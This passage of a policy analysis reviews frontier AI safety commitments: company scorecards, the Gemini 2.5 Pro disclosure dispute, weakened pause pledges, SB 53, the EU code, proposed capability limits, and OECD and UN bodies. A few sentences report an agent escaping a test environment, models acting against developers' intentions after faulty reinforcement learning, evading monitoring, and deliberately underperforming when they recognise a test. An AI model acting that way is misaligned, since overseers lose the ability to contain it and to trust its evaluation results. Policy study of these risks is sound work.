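SaferAI, which produced the grades, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every mark, so readers can check whether the marking was generous. Their study offers little evidence on whether companies keep their promises, but it helps explain why outsiders struggle to judge. If a company promises "appropriate" measures against "unacceptable" risk, nobody else can tell when it has broken that promise.

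### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest of the broad assessments. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

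| Company | White House commitments, 2024 evidence | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
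| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D- |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F |

The columns measure different things, so a fall from 80% to 34% does not mean that Anthropic got worse. But Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in all three, which makes it less likely that their lead is due to one scoring method. Google's position depends much more on the method, since it does well when researchers count what it has done and published, and badly when they count only firm promises in its framework.

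The index is a weaker test of compliance than its detail suggests. One of its 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, while others cover topics such as user privacy and military work. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still keep all its commitments.

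The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. On its scale, where an A is worth 4 points, Alibaba scored 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47, and neither had signed. Three signatories had similar or lower scores: Z.ai with 0.88, xAI with 0.65 and Mistral with 0.33. Five companies are far too few to prove anything, but signing alone seems to be a poor guide to how a company behaves.

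### What the scores miss

All three assessments rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly without disclosing it can score below one that tests poorly but publishes good reports. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so some companies may have kept the others without publishing any evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

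Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of each company's framework, not whether the company followed it. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report safety tests. Stelling and colleagues mention this lapse, but it did not lower xAI's mark. Their method also leaves out companies that ignored the Seoul promise altogether. Mistral published no framework and so got no mark, while Cohere published one and got 8%.

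In July 2025 TIME reported that SaferAI had rated Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower than in October 2024. Some of the drop may come from SaferAI's decision to grade only the companies' safety frameworks, when it had originally also counted research papers and reports on individual models.

To judge more reliably whether a company keeps its commitments, researchers would need to see its test records or rely on an auditor who had seen them. Six companies have promised to hire auditors under the White House accord, and those auditors could supply that evidence if the companies let them publish it.

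### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" on common tests. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics saw the missing card as a breach of promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul. A Google product director, Tulsee Doshi, had by then told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model was ready for full production. But TIME reported that Google had just made the model available to all its free users.

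Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with results from specific tests, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

That summer, 63 MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI UK wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when they test it.

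Google DeepMind answered that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outside groups had tested the model. It told TIME that these other groups included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said that UK AISI had received the model only after the release.

Google has a fair defence on timing, because the Seoul commitments do not say how soon a company must report on a new model. Its defence that the model was "experimental" is much less convincing. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and the commitments would mean very little if a company could avoid them by choosing that label.

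The parliamentarians' case is strongest on outside testing. Signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing risks, but Google took five months to confirm UK AISI's part. Its answer showed that the institute's test had come too late to affect the release. The late test was probably not a breach, since signatories agreed in the Seoul text to outside evaluation only "as appropriate". But in April the parliamentarians could not have argued the point properly, because they did not have the facts.

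The case also shows how a score based on public documents can be wrong. Anyone grading Google in July on whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro would have found no public evidence of testing.

Other companies behaved similarly. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool and published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Researchers also criticised Meta for disclosing little about Llama 4 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had picked Google because DeepMind is in London.

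### Rewriting the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0, published in February 2026, only commits Anthropic to consider a pause, and makes that depend on what its competitors are doing. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

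Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company would do little good if others carried on with weaker safeguards, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development. This argument has some merit, since a company that stops also loses the money and models it needs for its safety research, and it may lose its influence over the rest of the industry. Anthropic's framework still got the best grade of the nine in the index, partly because it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

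Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause first. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause that many companies and countries would join on terms everyone could verify. But the Future of Life Institute notes that neither has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide.

Like Anthropic, other companies have loosened their commitments. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

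A company that rewrites its framework does not automatically break the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. However, the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has no exception for what competitors do, so a company could follow its new framework and still break that promise. The new wording does not prove that any company has done this, but it makes it easier for a company to do so without admitting it.

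xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what a model could do, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4 came out, left those limits out. xAI may have had a good technical reason, since simple tests go out of date quickly. But without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a better measure or dropped the limits because they were inconvenient.

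Frequent revisions make compliance harder to check, even when each revision is sensible. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its word when it released a model must first find out which version applied that day.

### Why comply without a penalty?

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still lose customers, such as banks and hospitals, to suppliers they trust more. Researchers who care about safety may also leave or refuse to join. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

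These pressures work only if somebody finds out when a company breaks a commitment. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a safety test saves a company $10 million and that exposure would cost it $200 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is $4 million, so the company gains by skipping the test. At 10%, the expected loss is $20 million, so running the test is cheaper. The break-even chance is 5% ($10 million divided by $200 million).

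| Situation | Gain from skipping | Cost if exposed | Skipping pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| The law adds a $1 million fine | $10 million | $201 million | Just under 5% |
| Rivals skip the test, and waiting would lose $30 million in sales | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
| Customers soon forget the scandal | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |

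California's SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which hardly changes the result. A law can still matter a good deal if it makes exposure more likely, for example by requiring companies to publish reports or by protecting employees who speak up. Companies have done little voluntarily to protect such employees. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

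The third row quantifies the race to the bottom and shows why companies care whether their rivals comply. That concern may partly explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored so well on the White House commitments, since they meet regularly and can compare what they do. A simpler explanation is that they are some of the richest companies on the list.

Companies may also comply to avoid legislation, but this motive depends on a credible threat of a law. In 2024 Peter Kyle, who soon afterwards became Britain's technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans for AI legislation. The following month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nothing shows that the delay influenced Google, but the company had little reason then to fear a new British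 law.

The calculation leaves out accidents. A company has a reason to run a test even if nobody is watching, because the test may prevent an accident that would hurt the company itself. However, most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people.

### A comparison with the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also made voluntary safety commitments after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on safety and pollution. For many years the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not punish members who failed to meet the codes.

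Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. One possible reason is that membership improved companies' reputations whether or not they polluted less, which reduced the pressure on them to do so. The industry association later required members to be certified by outside auditors.

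AI companies may do better than the chemical companies did, because there are fewer of them and journalists watch them closely. But the economists could measure the effect of Responsible Care only because a separate law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had joined. AI has no comparable public record of skipped tests, security breaches and near misses covering companies both inside and outside the voluntary schemes.

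## How does one company's safety practice become common practice or law?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and California made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in September 2025. Governments added deadlines, incident reports and fines, but mostly left companies to decide how much risk is too much. Other practices are at an earlier stage, including OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable models may become.

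### From one policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model with more dangerous abilities before the company could continue. Anthropic promised to test models during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on the policy, so the idea came partly from outside industry. OpenAI published its own framework that December.

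The British government then encouraged other developers to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* argued that publication would let the public see how companies were carrying out earlier promises and help companies learn from each other. The government now expected every leading developer to publish such policies, but did not require it.

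In the Seoul commitments, companies accepted a deadline for publishing a framework and promised to hold back models whose risks were too high. Anthropic had set itself a fixed testing schedule, but the Seoul text calls for assessments during training only "as appropriate". A single schedule would have suited sixteen companies with very different models poorly, but without one, outsiders cannot tell when a company has missed a test.

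Researchers and officials worked out some of the detail. In August 2024 METR published a comparison of the existing policies, which showed a common structure that a company writing its first framework could copy. The AI Security Institute organised an invitation-only conference on designing frameworks and researched safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In a safety case, a company has to list the tests a model passed and explain why passing them means the model is safe to use.

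### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry has its own body for developing shared practices, a non-profit it funds called the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It identifies good practices, promotes research and helps companies share information with each other, governments and academics. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, which gives money from companies and philanthropists to outside researchers.

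The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on risk thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit and the deadline for frameworks. Its longer report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes how companies test whether models could help with weapons or serious cyber attacks. The report covers the field as a whole without attributing methods to particular companies. That probably makes members more willing to contribute, but readers can't use the report to find out which members follow these practices.

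In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as an attempt to break into a developer's systems; and evidence of "capabilities of concern", such as a model becoming much better at hacking. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a quick warning may protect several products.

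Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information with each other voluntarily and can do so before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting, by contrast, is usually one-way, from a company to an authority, and has a time limit, according to the Forum's slides for NIST. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US hearing in June 2026 that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for learning about frontier AI from the industry (Meserole (2026)). But the members' sharing channel is private, so the public has to rely on what the Forum chooses to publish.

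Competition law limits this cooperation. American and European law forbid competitors to agree to fix prices or restrict output, and exchanging confidential product plans can also be illegal. Sharing warnings about attacks is fairly safe, as the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Sharing evidence of a new capability is riskier, because it may reveal to competitors what a company is about to release.

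An agreement to delay new models would be even riskier under antitrust law because it would restrict what customers could buy. Good intentions might not protect the companies, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In a brief on sharing and reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. A government could give companies more certainty by defining which safety agreements are lawful, but it would have to stop them from using the exemption to keep out smaller competitors.

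### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify in detail how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer in one of the working groups, told TechInformed that the text was a "consensus built under real time pressure".

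The code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models, turns the framework into a set of procedures. Every signatory it covers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also report serious incidents by set deadlines. Signatories are expected to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

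The code mainly requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office, not to publish them. Officials may learn more this way, because companies can include details that would help an attacker if published. But the public, including journalists, can no longer check whether a company's conduct matches its promises unless the company publishes its framework anyway.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises less paperwork and more legal certainty to signatories that follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

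Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The large companies that Euronews named at the launch were still on it, so the changes were probably among smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". Meta refused to sign because it considered the code too restrictive, and was still not on the list in 2026.

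The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that these powers apply first to new models and from 2027 to models that were already on the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

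### What SB 53 makes compulsory

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025). They must also publish a report on each new frontier model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A company may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

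SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, to put the report's findings into SB 53. According to Steptoe, earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, but the final law includes neither.

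| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company, but the AI Office can challenge them | The company |
| Who sees the full framework | The public | The AI Office | The public, except for details the company may withhold |
| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | Expected, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must describe its approach |
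| Who can stop a model | The company | The company or the European Commission | The company |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 may also miss some of the models it was meant to cover. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). The law counts later training as well as the first run, so coverage may depend on how a company adds up the operations.

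The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside California's definition. Even a lower threshold may not work for long. The research group Epoch AI notes that when the EU drafted its Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, used 90 to 99% of the computing power. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, which the rules often don't count. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions.

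New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53 without waiting for this review. Newsom had called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California is still working out how detailed a company's framework must be and which incident reports need urgent attention.

### Britain tries best practice first

The UK's AI Security Institute wants to work out good practice with developers before anyone writes it into rules. Its plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed a September speech in which the Prime Minister committed Britain to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model.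 Testing a finished model just before release would be too late to deal with those risks.

The institute intends to develop practices with companies, other governments and technical bodies, including its American counterpart. It hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards, but it doesn't want to "mandate requirements". This approach suits an institute that has no legal powers and depends on companies for access. It also means a company can help write a practice and then decline to follow it.

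Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a much more demanding list. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy, including no legal powers to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to stop dangerous systems. Technical guidance cannot create any of these, but it could help inspectors enforce a law. If Parliament required companies to contain dangerous models during development, for example, inspectors would need to know what adequate containment looks like.

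### A proposed limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits goes well beyond publishing a framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

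As with safety frameworks, one company had acted alone first. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would also restrict competitors, so no company would bear that burden alone. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

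A week earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example would fall from about 2.08 to 1.39. Because a lower score means better prediction, companies would limit capability by agreeing on a minimum score.

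Perplexity is an attractive measure because it keeps falling as models improve, while models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Two companies can compare their scores only if they use the same text and units, but they could agree on those.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but considers loss an inadequate basis for a limit because it doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

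OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks more reinforcement learning could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

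His objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements. Those measurements have problems too. A model may perform worse on purpose if it recognises a test, and nobody has an agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research. Companies would also need to apply the limits before release. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, and the one from November is much more capable than the company's best public model.

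Competition law is another obstacle, because a joint ceiling on capability would restrict the quality of what companies sell. Kaplan describes the proposal as one that companies "could individually use", with each adopting the common limits for itself. That is probably legally safer than a contract between competitors, although companies that publicly coordinate their decisions could still face legal questions. As with the Seoul commitments, each company would also need a way to check on the others.

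### Does voluntary practice prepare good law?

The best argument for building on voluntary practice is that it can produce the evidence legislators lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which the state can use to check their claims and write better rules later. The report holds that SB 53 should not be the final step.

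Critics could point to the close ties between the people involved and the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group that advised Newsom and contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie report's advisers, has moved to OpenAI. Such moves mean that the industry's assumptions may end up in a law without any lobbying, though they don't prove that anyone wrote rules to please a future employer. They are also hard to avoid, because few people understand both frontier AI and public policy.

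These laws reflect more than what companies wanted. According to the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law also includes duties that most companies had not taken on voluntarily, such as protecting whistleblowers. Meta refused the European code, which suggests that it also contained more than what the industry liked.

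A narrower version of the criticism is more persuasive. California's final law kept the company-written framework but left out audits and shutdown requirements, which would have limited companies' control over their models. The EU went further, perhaps because it had passed a binding Act before work on the code began. Companies were then negotiating over how to comply, not whether they would have to.

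SB 53 can also discourage ambitious promises. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, each firm commitment increases the company's legal risk. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it gave a different reason, and the timing is only weak evidence that the law played a part. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, as the EU code does in part by naming four risks that companies cannot leave out.

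## What do the G7, OECD, G20 and United Nations add?

The G7, OECD, G20 and United Nations mainly add information and a wider membership. Unlike California and the European Commission, none of them can fine an AI company. Under a G7 scheme that the OECD runs, organisations have published 60 reports on how they manage AI risks, although nobody checks the answers. The UN now has a panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual meeting, both of which the United States opposed. G20 ministers agreed in September 2026 that each country should make its own policies.

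| Body | Members | Main product on AI | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | The Hiroshima code of conduct | To follow 11 voluntary actions |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | A questionnaire based on the G7's code | To answer in public, if they choose to |
| United Nations | 193 countries | A scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue | Nothing, though they may attend the Dialogue |
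| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The Chapel Hill statement | Nothing directly |

### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. Ministers adopted its two main texts that December, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). One is a set of principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI. The other is a more detailed code of conduct for developers, whose 11 actions include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

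The code included no way to show whether a company followed it. In 2024 the G7 therefore asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. The questionnaire is closer to self-reporting than monitoring, because companies decide whether to answer and how much to disclose.

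The first version of the OECD's reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, mostly open-ended and with no page limit. The OECD (2026) launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May. The new version adds checkboxes and distinguishes between organisations that build models, build applications on top of them, or only use them. Its questions cover how companies set thresholds for severe risks, who can approve a model's release, what evidence that person needs, and what precautions companies take during testing, such as limits on internet access.

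The form also has a yes-or-no question about whether any national AI safety institute takes part in a company's testing. A routine public answer could have settled part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner, but a yes or no would not have shown that UK AISI got the model after its release.

### Who has reported

| Country | First round, 2025 | Second round, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
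| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Between the two rounds, the total number of reports rose by ten, and the number from France also rose by ten. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version, so a host government's encouragement probably matters a good deal. The OECD list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in both rounds, but not Meta or xAI in either. It also includes a South Korean preparatory school and, in the second round, the operator of the Paris metro.

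More than 50 organisations pledged in May to report under version 2.0, but fewer than half of them were on the list six months later. The missing organisations included Amazon, which reported in 2025, and Mistral AI, which had also failed to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so these companies can still keep their pledge, but they seem to have missed the 1 September cut-off for its next analysis.

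### What one report discloses

A long list of reports can contain little new information. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the company's own Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, and most of the 36 contain nothing else. The other three are a bare "yes" to a question about using incident reports, an answer on staff training, and one on how users know they are talking to an AI.

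Some answers do add a detail, such as Anthropic's mention that it signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Linking to existing pages also saves a company from writing the same thing for every forum. But the company can change those pages later, so a reader who opens the 2025 report today may not find what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025, which a dated report ought to preserve.

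### Does anyone check the answers?

The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them. Organisations that report can get recognition under the scheme's brand, but the OECD warns that this recognition does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. A customer who sees the brand on a company's website could easily mistake it for an endorsement or certification.

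Bogen and colleagues examined 24 first-round reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming without giving error rates or other results, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. Thirteen reports covered a whole organisation's practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. These differences in scope make it hard to compare companies, which was one purpose of the scheme. Large developers that could have said the most sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links instead.

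The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 reports and is more favourable. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger companies were testing ways to mark AI-generated content, though few had adopted them widely. Several participants said filling in the form had improved communication between their technical staff, lawyers and executives. Because these findings rely on self-reports from organisations that volunteered, they cannot show that risk management improved across the industry.

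Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because it might penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. However, Bogen and colleagues note that a company with better practices gains little reputation from reporting if outsiders can't see the difference. They suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. That would help readers without the OECD having to score the reports.

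### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require the Panel's 40 members to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and to disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel's remit excludes military AI.

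The Panel summarises existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". It can therefore tell governments that a safeguard fails, but not which law to pass. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

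The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. The report's seven areas cover subjects including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), advice the Panel could hardly have given under its mandate.

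According to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, the two chairs see the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. This is the strongest reason to think it adds something to the summits' safety report. A government with no testing institute may more readily accept evidence from a body whose members it helped appoint, even if much of the underlying research is the same.

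### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By comparison, 89 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

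The meeting's main product was a summary by the chairs, published in September. Governments did not negotiate it, so it does not commit them to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence". One is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Few governments would dispute either point, and neither specifies what frontier developers should do.

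The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task because its chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI internationally. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews its wider digital agreement, in the session that starts in September 2027. Neither body has a dedicated budget under the resolution, so the UN must support them from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may also contribute money if they do so publicly.

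### The American objection

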